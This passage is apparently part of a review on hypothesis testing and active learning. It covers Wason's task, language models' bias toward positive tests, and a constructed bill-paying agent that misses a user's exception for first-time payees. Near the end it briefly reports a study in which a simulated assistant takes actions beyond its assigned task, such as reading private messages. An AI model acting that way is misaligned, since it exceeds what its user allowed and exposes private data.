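| 6, 4, 2 | negative | no | none |
| 3, 5, 9 | negative | yes | refutes it |

Every set of rising even numbers is also a set of rising numbers, so a positive test of the rising-even hypothesis always gets a yes. No number of positive tests will remove either rule from the version space. A negative test can separate the two rules only if its numbers rise and are not all even.

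Random questions would expose this mistake fairly quickly. If a program draws each number at random from 1 to 100, about 14% of the sets are in increasing order without being all even, so ten random sets would refute the hypothesis 78% of the time.

The six students whose first announced rule was right had proposed an average of eight sets before announcing it, and the 22 who were wrong had proposed an average of 3.7. Fifteen of those 22 had never proposed a set that conflicted with a reason they had already given. Wason also calculated each student's ratio of conflicting to compatible sets, which averaged 1.79 for the six and 0.24 for the 22. Because he compared each set with all the student's earlier reasons, the ratio rises when a student changes hypothesis as well as when a student tries to refute one.

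One first-year student's record shows how slowly positive tests can widen a hypothesis. She proposed 8-10-12, 14-16-18, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5, and announced that each number was two more than the last. When told this was wrong, she tried 2-6-10 and 1-50-99 and announced that the middle number was the average of the other two. She then tried 3-10-17 and 0-3-6, and announced nearly the same rule in different words. Her ninth set, 12-8-4, was the first that did not fit the hidden rule. She made one more wrong announcement before she tried 1-4-9 and found the rule after 17 minutes.

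All her wrong rules fitted every answer she had received, and she gave them up because Wason told her they were wrong. He points out that in real life no such authority tells people whether a conclusion is right.

### When positive tests are a good choice

Wason chose a rule that people were almost certain to miss if they tested cases that fit their hypothesis. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, replied that this habit works well on many other problems. They distinguish testing cases that the hypothesis excludes from testing cases likely to prove it wrong. The two are the same in Wason's task, but not in general.

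The table takes the hypothesis "increasing by two" and changes the true rule.

| True rule | Hypothesis is | Can a positive test refute it? | Can a negative test refute it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any rising numbers | too narrow | no | yes (2, 4, 7 gets a yes) |
| Three even numbers | partly right | yes (1, 3, 5 gets a no) | yes (4, 6, 2 gets a yes) |
| Consecutive even numbers | too broad | yes (1, 3, 5 gets a no) | no |

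A learner usually doesn't know which row applies, but may have some idea of how common the target is. Suppose a disease affects 1% of people and the hypothesis also picks out 1%, half of whom have the disease. A positive test, which checks someone the hypothesis picks out, refutes the hypothesis half the time. A negative test checks someone from the other 99% and refutes the hypothesis only if that person has the disease. These missed patients make up 0.5% of the population, so a negative test refutes the hypothesis about once in 200 tests.

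If the hypothesis and the target both cover a share p of the cases, a positive test is (1 − p)/p times as likely as a negative test to refute a wrong hypothesis. Positive tests are therefore more likely to do so when p is below one half, and Klayman and Ha argue that most real hypotheses concern a minority of cases.

The calculation assumes that the hypothesis covers about as many cases as the target rule. If it covers fewer, either kind of test may be better. If the learner has correctly described only part of the target, positive tests can never refute the hypothesis, because every case that fits it also fits the target. Sets of rising numbers are also a minority, about a sixth of all possible sets, but "increasing by two" covers only a tiny part of that sixth.

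Which cases to check also depends on which of the two errors is worse. An employer who mainly wants to avoid hiring incompetent people should check the applicants who look competent, while a doctor who mainly wants to avoid missing an infectious disease should check the people who seem healthy.

Klayman and Ha describe another kind of question that takes fewer tries to find target members the hypothesis misses. The learner takes a case already known to belong to the target and checks whether the hypothesis covers it. In the disease example, half of all known patients fall outside the hypothesis, so this check refutes it as often as a positive test does, and it also reveals missed patients, which positive tests cannot. But the known cases must have been found without using the hypothesis. If doctors had diagnosed only people with the suspected risk factors, every known patient would fit it.

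Changing the labels can also help. Klayman and Ha cite a 1980 experiment in which Tweney and others used Wason's rule but called the sets that fitted it DAX and the rest MED. Participants made even fewer negative tests than usual but succeeded much more often, because they treated DAX and MED as two rules and made positive tests of both. For example, someone who thinks DAX means "rising even numbers" might try 3, 5, 9 as an example of MED. This is also a negative test of their DAX rule, and hearing that the set is DAX refutes that rule.

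### How this differs from uncertainty sampling

A learner using uncertainty sampling asks about cases it is unsure of, while one using positive testing asks about cases where it expects a yes. In *Self-Directed Learning Favors Local, Rather Than Global, Uncertainty*, Markant, Settles and Gureckis (2015) model confirmatory questioning as the reverse of uncertainty sampling, a preference for the cases the learner can classify most confidently. Their measure scores a confident no the same as a confident yes, whereas a strict positive tester would ask only about cases where it expects a yes.

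Suppose a learner gives three cases probabilities of 0.99, 0.5 and 0.01 of fitting the rule. The positive tester asks about the first, and the uncertainty sampler asks about the second. Neither asks about the third, so both miss it if it fits the rule.

In Dasgupta and Hsu's four-group example, a positive tester would miss B, as uncertainty sampling does, because it would ask only about D and the right half of C. A learner that alternated between the two methods would therefore still miss B. The methods would differ on the opposite error, where a group deep inside the predicted "+" region is really "−". A positive tester could find that group, but an uncertainty sampler would have no reason to look there.

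Both blind spots depend on the learner acting on a single hypothesis. A student who thought "rising even numbers" and "any rising numbers" equally likely would be completely unsure whether 3, 5, 9 fits, so uncertainty sampling would pick the question that separates the two rules. Query by committee relies on the same principle, and it also fails if neither the true rule nor one close to it is among the candidates.

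### Learners who choose and learners who watch

Questions that suit one learner's hypothesis may be less useful to a learner with a different hypothesis. In *Is it better to select or to receive?*, Markant and Gureckis (2014) tested this with a category-learning task. Participants learned which of two television channels an antenna would receive. Each antenna was a circle with a line through it, and the circle's size and the line's angle varied.

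The experiment compared three ways of learning:

- Choosers designed an antenna on screen and then saw its channel.
- Receivers saw antennas that a program had drawn at random from a fixed distribution for each channel.
- Yoked learners saw exactly the same antennas as one of the choosers, in the same order, but had no say in the choice.

For some participants, the channel depended on one feature, such as whether the circle was larger than a certain size. In this condition, choosers were more accurate than receivers. They spread their first questions over the whole range of antennas and then moved gradually towards the boundary between the channels. MacDonald and Frank (2016) replicated the advantage of active learning in two further experiments.

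For other participants, the channel depended on size and angle together, so the boundary was a diagonal line. Choosers did no better than receivers on this rule, and both groups' answers mostly fitted simpler rules that used only one feature.

Markant and Gureckis attribute the differences to a "hypothesis-dependent sampling bias". Suppose a chooser suspects that circles wider than 5 cm receive channel 1, and asks about two antennas with the same angle and circles 4.9 and 5.1 cm wide. The answers are very informative for the chooser, but a yoked learner who suspects that the angle matters learns almost nothing about that idea, because both antennas have the same angle. Markant and Gureckis use existing models of how people test hypotheses in sequence to show that this bias can make choosing one's own examples work better than watching someone else's choices. They also report that people's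 performance depended on both their role in collecting the examples and the structure of the problem.

A simpler explanation is that people pay more attention when they choose the examples themselves. Extra attention should help with both kinds of rule, so the lack of an advantage on the diagonal rule is evidence against this explanation. The evidence is not conclusive, because the diagonal rule may have been too hard for extra attention to make a difference.

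The sampling explanation fits the diagonal rule better. A learner who chooses the examples but considers only rules about size, or only rules about angle, will ask questions that refine one of those rules and may never collect examples that would suggest combining the two. In *Effects of Biased Hypothesis Generation on Self-Directed Category Learning*, Markant (2019) found that the way a task represented its features influenced which boundaries people considered. The advantage of choosing examples therefore depends on whether the learner thinks of the right kind of rule.

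A yoked learner resembles a successor model because both learn from examples that another learner chose. The three groups correspond to the three quantities in Tomanek and Morik's measure of reuse: a learner's performance with examples it chose, with examples another learner chose, and with random examples.

Yoked learners are an imperfect analogy for successor models. A successor model usually trains on the finished set and can go through it many times, whereas a yoked learner sees one example at a time and may have forgotten the early ones before thinking of the hypothesis that would have made them useful. Choosers and yoked learners also have the same kind of mind and differ mainly in their current hypothesis, while many model swaps change which rules the learner can represent. The closest equivalent among the model swaps is Hahn and colleagues' pair of networks with the same architecture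 but different training. Finally, people may get bored when someone else picks their examples, but programs do not.

### People settle one boundary at a time

The movement towards the boundary suggests that people sometimes use a form of uncertainty sampling. With only two channels, the usual uncertainty scores agree, so it was impossible to tell which form people used. Markant and colleagues therefore ran a new experiment that could distinguish the forms.

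Suppose a learner thinks one antenna is equally likely to receive channel 1 or channel 2 and certain not to receive channel 3, while a second antenna is equally likely to receive any of the three. The second antenna has higher entropy, so selecting by entropy means asking about it. If each candidate rule makes definite predictions, entropy also equals the information the learner should expect to gain from the answer, so asking about the second antenna is better.

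People tended to prefer questions of the first kind. Markant and colleagues call this a preference for local over global uncertainty, and suggest that it reflects limits on how many possibilities a person can consider at once. This strategy also resembles the scientific practice of changing one variable at a time. But someone who settles one boundary before starting on the next will have learned little about the later ones if they run out of questions early.

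In *A preference for the unpredictable over the informative during self-directed learning*, Markant and Gureckis (2014) found that people ask the questions whose answers they find hardest to predict. This is often efficient, but their sense of uncertainty can also mislead them into wasting questions when some sources are less reliable than others. Uncertainty sampling wastes questions in the same way on Argamon-Engelson and Dagan's biased coin.

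### Language models on Wason's task

Two studies from 2026 gave versions of Wason's task to language models. The first, *Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026), tested eight models. Three of these ran both with and without a thinking mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, for 11 configurations in all.

Each of the 80 games started with three numbers that fitted four rules, one of which was the hidden rule. For example, 97, 67, 37 fit the rules "all prime", "all positive", "in non-increasing order" and "at least one prime". In each of 45 rounds, the model stated its current guess, proposed three numbers and learned whether they fitted the hidden rule. It received no feedback on the guess.

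With the ordinary instructions, success ranged from 6% for Qwen3-8B without thinking to 73% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. This measure is generous because a game counted as a success if any guess was right, even if the model later abandoned it. Jhaveri and colleagues report the ratio of negative to positive tests, as Wason did. Those ratios mean that every configuration used more positive tests than negative ones, with positive tests making up between 58% and 88% of the total.

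Configurations that made more negative tests tended to succeed more often, with or without thinking. Thinking also raised success, but it did not make the questions more balanced. For Qwen3-32B, it raised success from 33% to 41%, while the share of positive tests rose from 67% to 88%. A model can evidently find more rules by reasoning better about the answers it gets, even if its questions are more one-sided.

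The study also does not track whether a positive test was the wrong choice at the time. For example, if the hidden rule is "all prime" and the model guesses "all positive", only a positive test can show that the guess is wrong.

In *FALSIFYBENCH*, Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi (2026) built games that used words instead of numbers and in which the first hypothesis was likely to be too narrow. A model might see "pocketed bat", "skimmer" and "tarsius glis", which are all vertebrates, when the hidden rule was "animal". On each of up to 20 turns, it could propose three more items or guess the rule, and it was told when a guess was wrong. Another copy of the same model answered the questions.

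Bertolazzi and colleagues tested 12 models on 100 games each. GPT-5.2-Chat found the rule in 75% of games and GPT-OSS-120B in 68%. Among the models without extended reasoning, DeepSeek-V3.1 did best at 41%, and the others reached 33% to 35%. Two small reasoning models did worse, with Qwen3.5-9B at 21% and GPT-5-Nano at 12%.

Positive tests made up 66% to 82% of the questions from the models without extended reasoning, but only 27% of those from GPT-5.2-Chat. Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between the share of positive tests and success was −0.78. The link was also strong in a regression on all 1,200 games that controlled for general differences between models. Based on that regression, a game with an estimated 60% chance of success at 30% positive tests would have about a 22% chance at 70%.

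These are associations, and the regression did not adjust for the difficulty of each game. Some games required the model to get from "falcon" to "animal", others only from "vertebrate" to "animal", and this difference could affect both the questions and the result. Errors in the answers are a less likely explanation. On a sample that a person checked, most models answered 85% to 95% of the questions correctly, and games with a detected error had nearly the same success rate as other games after accounting for the share of positive tests.

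Another model compared each hypothesis with the hidden rule to check that negative tests were the right choice. For nearly every model tested, the hypothesis was too narrow on more than half of the turns, and only a negative test can refute a hypothesis that is too narrow. Models that made more positive tests refuted their own hypotheses less often (rank correlation −0.94), but much of that link follows from the design of the games.

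After refuting a hypothesis, a model still has to think of a better one. Llama-4-Maverick refuted its hypothesis on 18% of turns and GPT-5-Nano on 27%, yet Llama-4-Maverick solved nearly three times as many games. Failed games also contained more hypotheses that only partly overlapped with the hidden rule. In 92% of the games that GPT-5.2-Chat lost, it had at some point considered a rule about spelling, such as all the words starting with the same letter. Similarly, in the antenna task, choosing questions did not help people who had the wrong kind of rule in mind.

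Neither study compares the models' questions with random ones or gives one model's questions and answers to another model. The studies therefore provide evidence about missed regions but do not show whether the answers would be reusable.

### What instructions and further training changed

Jhaveri and colleagues also tried two remedies that psychologists had developed for people. Testing an intervention gives stronger evidence of cause and effect than a correlation does. In "Think in opposites", the model has to pick a feature of the example, propose numbers with the opposite feature and check whether they still fit the rule. In "Dual goal", it has to state one rule for the DAX label and another for the MED label.

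The table averages their published results over the six configurations with thinking and the five without. The positive-test shares are again converted from ratios.

| Instructions | Thinking: success | Thinking: positive tests | No thinking: success | No thinking: positive tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 42% | 78% | 19% | 70% |
| Think in opposites | 55% | 69% | 25% | 69% |
| Dual goal | 57% | 61% | 13% | 69% |

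The paper's headline improvement, from 42% to 56%, matches the results for the thinking configurations alone. Both remedies produced statistically significant gains in those configurations. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which already made the most negative tests of the six, gained the least, from 73% to 78%.

When the models could not think first, the two remedies hardly changed their questions on average. Thinking in opposites still raised the success rate slightly, but the dual goal lowered it, from 33% to 10% for Qwen3-32B. Stating two rules at once may have been too hard for a model that could not work through them first. The remedies also change more than the share of negative tests. Thinking in opposites, for example, suggests a way to judge which features matter, so the gains can't all be credited to better questions.

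In a second task, the model has to find out which objects turn on a machine and how they combine. The benefit of thinking in opposites also depended on the model here. Average success rose from 52% to 62% for five models with thinking, but stayed at about 44% for four without.

A developer can also train the habit into a model so that the instructions are no longer needed. Jhaveri and colleagues recorded questions that Qwen3 models asked under the think-in-opposites instructions, then trained models to produce those questions under the ordinary instructions. The 72,000 training questions came from games whose rules were not used in the test. A model trained on its own recorded questions did about as well as it had with the think-in-opposites instructions. The 8-billion-parameter model's success rate almost tripled when it was trained on the 32-billion-parameter model's questions.

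The trained habit partly carried over to the task with the machine. Models trained only on number games improved on that task, but not to the level of untrained models given the think-in-opposites instructions for it. On competition mathematics, where a model could retry after being told its answer was wrong, the trained 8-billion-parameter model eventually solved 60% of one problem set, up from 33%. The 32-billion-parameter model's gain, from 73% to 80%, was too small to distinguish from chance.

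## Agents that learn a user's rule from their own questions

An AI agent that pays someone's bills may have to learn, from a few questions, which payments that person wants to approve before the agent makes them. The agent chooses its own training examples by choosing what to ask, so it can miss part of the user's rule, and the answers it saves may not help a later model. In the constructed example below, the user always answers correctly and never changes the rule, so any mistake comes from the agent's choice of questions.

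### A payments agent that asks only about amounts

Suppose the agent will handle 1,000 payments. The user wants to approve the 100 that exceed £500, as well as 50 smaller ones because they go to payees the user has never paid before. The agent assumes that only the amount matters. It knows that a £20 payment needs no approval and a £2,000 payment does. It then repeatedly asks about a payment halfway between the highest amount known not to need approval and the lowest amount known to need it. All ten of these payments go to payees the user has paid before.

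| Question | Amount | Needs approval? | Remaining range for the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | £1,010.00 | yes | £20.00 to £1,010.00 |
| 2 | £515.00 | yes | £20.00 to £515.00 |
| 3 | £267.50 | no | £267.50 to £515.00 |
| 4 | £391.25 | no | £391.25 to £515.00 |
| 5 | £453.13 | no | £453.13 to £515.00 |
| 6 | £484.06 | no | £484.06 to £515.00 |
| 7 | £499.53 | no | £499.53 to £515.00 |
| 8 | £507.27 | yes | £499.53 to £507.27 |

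The eight answers narrow the threshold to a range about £8 wide (£1,980/2⁸). The agent is confident about every payment outside that range, but it is wrong about the 50 small payments to first-time payees. These are 5% of all payments and a third of the 150 that need approval.

As in the four-group example, more questions of the same kind would not reveal the mistake, because some threshold will fit any answers the user gives.

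The agent could even misread an answer about a first-time payee. Suppose the fourth question, about £391.25, happened to involve a new payee and the user said "yes". An agent that considers only amounts would conclude that the threshold is below £391.25. The later answers, about known payees, would all be "no", so the agent would settle on a threshold just below £391.25. It would then ask for unnecessary approval on some payments and still miss most of the exceptions.

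### What other questions would change

Twenty payments picked at random would include at least one of the 50 exceptions about 64% of the time. The user might say "yes" to a £60 payment after saying "no" to one of £300. No threshold fits both answers, so the agent would learn that its rule is incomplete, even if it did not yet know why. But only about two of the 20 would exceed £500, so the agent would usually know the threshold much less precisely than after the eight halving questions.

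Asking one question about each payee type would certainly find the exception, and would add only one question to the eight. The question about a first-time payee has to involve a small payment, because a £2,000 payment to one needs approval under either rule. The agent also has to consider that payee type might matter. If it listed ten such features, it might need ten extra questions.

The user could also volunteer the exception, for example by answering the third question with "no, unless I've never paid them before". The agent then needs no extra question, but this can happen only if it accepts more than a yes or no and the user thinks of the exception at that moment.

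### Why a later model cannot recover the exception

Now suppose a developer replaces the agent with a model that does consider payee type, and gives it the ten saved answers. Rule A, "over £500", fits all of them. So does rule B, "over £500, or to a first-time payee". Both rules predict every saved answer equally well, so Bayes' rule gives

P(B | answers) / P(A | answers) = P(B) / P(A).

The saved answers don't change the relative odds of the two rules, and more answers about known payees wouldn't either. The new model might favor B because new payees are a common sign of fraud, but that preference would come from its training, not from the saved answers. Importance weights can't help either, because the old agent had no chance of asking about a first-time payee.

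If the log includes the payees, the new model can still detect that all ten were known and ask about a new one. If the old agent saved only amounts, the new model cannot detect this gap.

### Early evidence from people

In *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 question people and then predict their decisions, a method they call generative active task elicitation (GATE). Each of the 388 participants spent up to five minutes on one of three subjects: which online articles they would read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, or which strings look like valid email addresses. GPT-4 made up cases for them to judge, asked yes-or-no questions, or asked open-ended questions.

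Participants then judged a separate set of cases, and Li and colleagues measured how much probability GPT-4 gave to each person's actual answers. The article test used real newspaper and magazine pieces. The researchers wrote the cases for the other two tests themselves, so those cases do not reflect how often each kind arises in practice. The score is also an average, so it could hide poor predictions on a group of cases that the questions never covered.

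For all three subjects, the study had some participants write a description of their preferences instead of answering GPT-4's questions. The questions gave better predictions than these descriptions in most settings. For articles only, other participants judged articles drawn at random from a pool of 160,000, or drawn in turn from 15 clusters. GPT-4's questions, especially the open-ended ones, did significantly better than both ways of choosing articles.

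This does not isolate the effect of choosing the questions, because an open-ended answer can convey much more than a yes or no about one article. A side experiment comes closer. GPT-4 simulated readers with different backgrounds, and a program chose up to five articles for them to judge. Random, uncertainty-based and cluster-based selection did about equally well. The researchers had already narrowed the pool to a few hundred varied articles, which may have made the random questions more useful than usual.

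Users can volunteer exceptions to a rule when an agent questions them, but they may leave some out despite trying to be thorough. When GPT-4 asked one participant whether email addresses could contain special characters such as "+" or "_", the participant allowed the underscore but not the plus sign. Another wrote that an address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one that ended in ".edu". People who described their own taste in articles rated how well they had covered it at 5.3 out of 7 before seeing the test cases, but only 3.9 afterwards.

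Li and colleagues also instructed GPT-4 to ask about aspects that earlier questions had not covered. An agent with such instructions seems more likely than the payments agent to ask about first-time payees. This is an inference, because the study did not test the instructions separately.

### Comparisons in newer studies

Much of the later work replaces people with simulated users. *Cold-Start Personalization via Bayesian Adaptive Questioning* (Bose, Li and colleagues, 2026) directly compares the questions its system, CAPE, asks with random ones. CAPE learns what style of answer a user wants, such as formal definitions or real-world examples. It first learns from other users' complete profiles which preferences tend to go together. It then asks a new user five questions and predicts the whole profile, including preferences it never asked about.

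The tests used medical, mathematical, social and commonsense problems that were not in CAPE's training data, with 50 simulated users per problem. Five adaptive questions closed 24% of the gap in how well responses matched the users' preferences, compared with 21% for five random questions. Six random questions did as well as five adaptive ones.

Knowledge of other users mattered more than the choice of questions. On a scale where 0% is a generic response and 100% is one written with the full profile, responses based only on the population's average preferences scored 72% to 82%. CAPE's questions added four to six percentage points. This suggests that a payments agent that knew how other people handle new payees might get the exception right without asking, but it could be confidently wrong about a user who differs from most people.

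Training a model to ask questions did not reliably help. Bose and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter language model with reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for how well its final response suited the user. In one medical example, it asked eight users with different preferences the same first three questions, none of which matched anything those users cared about. On the mathematics problems, it never changed its next question in response to an answer. In *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models*, Montazeralghaem, Boutilier and colleagues (2025) had more success by removing answers from a user's profile one at a time and training a model to ask questions that would restore them. They report that this made the model better at eliciting preferences.

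Other benchmarks measure whether asking questions helps at all. *PrefDisco* (2025) compared how 21 models responded with no information about the user, with the chance to ask questions, and with the user's full profile. According to Bose and colleagues, 29% of attempts to ask produced a response that fit the user worse than a generic one. These comparisons do not show whether well-chosen questions work better than random ones.

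Simulated users also tend to volunteer less than the person who mentioned the plus sign. In *Do LLMs Recognize Your Latent Preferences?* (2025), the user only answers the model's questions, and CAPE's simulated users also volunteer nothing. Such tests measure what a model can find through its own questions, but they may overstate how many exceptions it would miss with a talkative user.

Language models can leave whole areas unexplored when they interview users about requirements. *ReqElicitGym* (2026) tests whether models can uncover requirements that a client has not stated. The models found a moderate share of the requirements about interaction and content, but for almost every model and setting, they found less than 1% of those about style, such as visual appearance. The benchmark can detect this gap because it scores each type of requirement separately against a known list.

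In *From Chat to Interview* (2026), an agent called OntoAgent uses a structured list of requirement types to decide what to ask next. Over 101 scenarios, it uncovered more requirements than other language-model interviewers and used its questions more efficiently. This supports asking one question per type, although the list covers only the types someone included.

*Is That Clear?* (2026) could directly test the parts of a rule that the assistant doesn't ask about. Each scenario contains three decisions, and the assistant asks about two of them. The researchers can then compare the effects of violating a preference related to a question with the effects of violating one that isn't. The researchers wrote the questions in advance, so the study doesn't cover questions that the assistant chooses.

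### Memory passed from one model to another

A limited search of recent preprints found no experiment that gives a second model the questions one model asked, along with the user's answers, and compares the result with giving it random questions and their answers. The side experiment by Li and colleagues came close by accident. GPT-4 did not provide the probabilities they needed to compute entropy, so an older model, text-davinci-003, selected the uncertain articles and GPT-4 made the predictions. Those articles were about as useful as random ones, but the experiment did not include articles selected by GPT-4 for comparison.

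The closest recent evidence concerns agents' memory. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026), in *Learning on the Job*, tested two models on 97 simulated banking tasks, with four attempts at each. After each conversation, the model wrote a rule for that kind of situation. If it had failed, it first saw the correct actions. The researchers then froze each model's store of rules and gave it to the other model. The table shows the average success rates.

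| Model | No memory | The other model's rules | Its own rules, written as it went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 6.4% | 28.9% | 17.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24.8% | 31.4% | 39.7% |

Both models did better with the other model's rules than with none. The last column includes first attempts, when the store was empty or still filling, so it understates the value of a model's own rules. Even so, Mistral solved only 24% of the tasks on its fourth attempt with its own rules, fewer than it solved with Claude's rules.

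These results may not apply to questions that an agent chooses itself. The rules came from corrections to failed tasks, whether or not the model had been unsure about those tasks, and the study did not compare them with a random set of rules. The test also used the same 97 tasks in new conversations, so it does not show what happens in situations that no rule covers. The researchers work for the company that makes the memory system.

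Other studies also found that memory often transfers, but imperfectly. In *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026), coding agents did better with another model's memories than with none, but best with their own. The paper suggests that memories may contain biases specific to the model that wrote them. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) found that descriptions of users written with a weaker model could help a stronger one predict those users' preferences. Tablan and colleagues also cite *MemCollab* (2026), where a model did worse with memory copied directly from another model than with no memory.

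What the memory covers may matter more than which model wrote it. *What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (2026) found that moving memory to a different dataset caused much more trouble than moving it to a different model. This is consistent with the payments example, where the new model could interpret all ten answers correctly and still have no information about first-time payees.

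### Random questions and rival hypotheses

Any remedy has to be worth the attention it takes from the user. *When to Ask a Question* (2026) models this trade-off by making the user's benefit depend on both the number of questions and how well the result fits. But it assumes the agent already knows how preferences are distributed, and the payments agent does not know this.

In a study by Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people who had to approve or deny each of 18 actions by a simulated assistant spent 142 seconds doing so, or about 8 seconds per decision. If each of the agent's questions took roughly as long, the eight halving questions would take about a minute, and the 59 random questions that give a 95% chance of reaching an exception would take about eight minutes.

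The agent can spread random questions over time, for example by asking about a random 5% of the payments it would otherwise make without approval. These 45 questions per 1,000 payments would take about six minutes to answer and would have about a 92% chance of including at least one exception. They would also concern real payments, just as lawyers' random checks concern real rejected documents. No study covered here tests this on an agent, so the support for it comes from the arithmetic and from evidence in other fields.

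Asking some random questions would probably reduce accuracy only slightly. In both simulations that compared chosen questions with random ones, choosing saved at most about one question. However, CAPE's random questions each covered a different preference, so they were closer to one question per type than to random payments. Halving is much more efficient in problems with a threshold, so the payments agent should keep its halving questions and add random ones. *An Interactive Evolutionary Multiobjective Optimization Algorithm Based on Interpretable Active Preference Learning* (2026) gives similar advice for a program that searches for a person's preferred design, because asking only about the current best option can leave the program stuck on one that is better only than similar designs.

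An agent that keeps several hypotheses can need fewer questions than one that asks at random. If it considers both rule A and rule B, it can distinguish between them with one question about a small payment to a first-time payee. If it has ten possible exceptions to check, it can ask whether a £20 payment with all ten features needs approval. A "no" rules out all ten. If one feature alone triggers approval, the user says "yes", and four more questions, each halving the remaining candidates, are enough to identify it. This assumes that the features don't interact and that one payment can plausibly have them all.

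*BED-LLM* (2025) provides some evidence for this approach. It tries to pick questions whose answers will best separate the possible profiles of a user. In a test with 200 simulated film fans, it led to better recommendations than either simply prompting a model to ask questions or choosing questions by entropy. A judge model rated the recommendations against each fan's full hidden profile. The approach still depends on having the right hypothesis among the candidates, and the language models in the rule-finding games often did not have it.

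### Recording how and why the agent asked

Recording selection probabilities requires nothing from the user, but it is useful only if the agent chose some questions at random. In the 5% check, each of the 900 payments the agent would not have asked about had a 1 in 20 chance of selection, so finding two exceptions would suggest about 40 among the 900.

Recording the agent's reasons for its questions could also help. If the agent records that it asked about £391.25 because that was halfway between two amounts, a later model can infer that the agent was not testing payee type. Recording the full details of each payment is probably more useful, because the later model can then check for any feature that never varied.

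*Hedwig* (2026) describes a coding agent that learns when to check in with a developer and briefly explains what triggered each check-in, including any link to earlier interactions. The explanations are for the developer, and whether they would help a successor model is an open question.

### Abstaining where the agent has no answers

An agent can also decline to act on its own in cases its questions have not covered. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) sets a design goal that a system must either block or ask about any action its current policy does not cover. The benefit depends on how the agent decides whether a case is covered.

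Low confidence is a poor way to identify cases that an agent's questions haven't covered. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) recommends involving the user when a model that predicts permissions has low confidence, but the payments agent is very confident about first-time payees, so it wouldn't ask about them. Yan measured a similar problem in a program that uses a language model to sort an agent's tools by what they can do, such as spending money or deleting files. When the user had forbidden one type of action in a test, the program failed to stop 14% of the tools that could perform it. Sending low-confidence cases to the user reduced this to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions from 4% to 7%. The program made the remaining errors with high confidence.

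A better test is whether the new case differs from every case the user has judged. The payments agent would then stop and ask at the first small payment to a new payee. If such payments need no approval, the user loses only a few seconds. Otherwise, the user sees a payment they wanted to check. It is difficult to decide which differences matter. Every payment has a new date or reference number, so an agent that counted these differences would ask about every payment. An agent that compared only amounts would miss the new payee.

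Abstaining also works only if the user answers carefully. In the main experiment by Yan, 113 people supervised an assistant that took seven actions beyond its assigned task, such as reading private messages. People who judged every action approved 40% of the extra actions. Others first wrote standing rules for four types of action, and chose "ask me" for 81% of the rules. When the assistant then asked them about the extra actions, they approved 67%. Some people may have wanted those actions, and the groups were not fully randomised because all later recruits went into the rule-writing group. Still, a real user's approval is weaker evidence of the user's rule than the payments example assumes.

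### Rechecking after a model change

A change of model is a natural time to look for gaps in the saved answers, and sometimes the developer has to. *Don't Start Over* (2026) covers systems that store each user's preferences as numerical vectors made for one model, which become useless when another model replaces it. Written answers avoid this problem, but a new model may still interpret them differently. *MIGRO* (2026) notes this effect of replacing the model, although the memory system it describes remained better than no memory under each model as its contents passed through models from three families.

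The new payments model could first list the features that never varied in the log and ask one question about each. It could also compare its predictions with the old model's on recent payments and ask about the disagreements, as in query by committee. If the new model predicted that payments to first-time payees need approval, the two models would disagree about all 50 exceptions, and one answer might settle them.

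None of the studies above tests such a recheck, so its benefit is inferred from how active learning works elsewhere. Comparing the models takes little of the user's time when they mostly agree, but it would miss any mistake they share.
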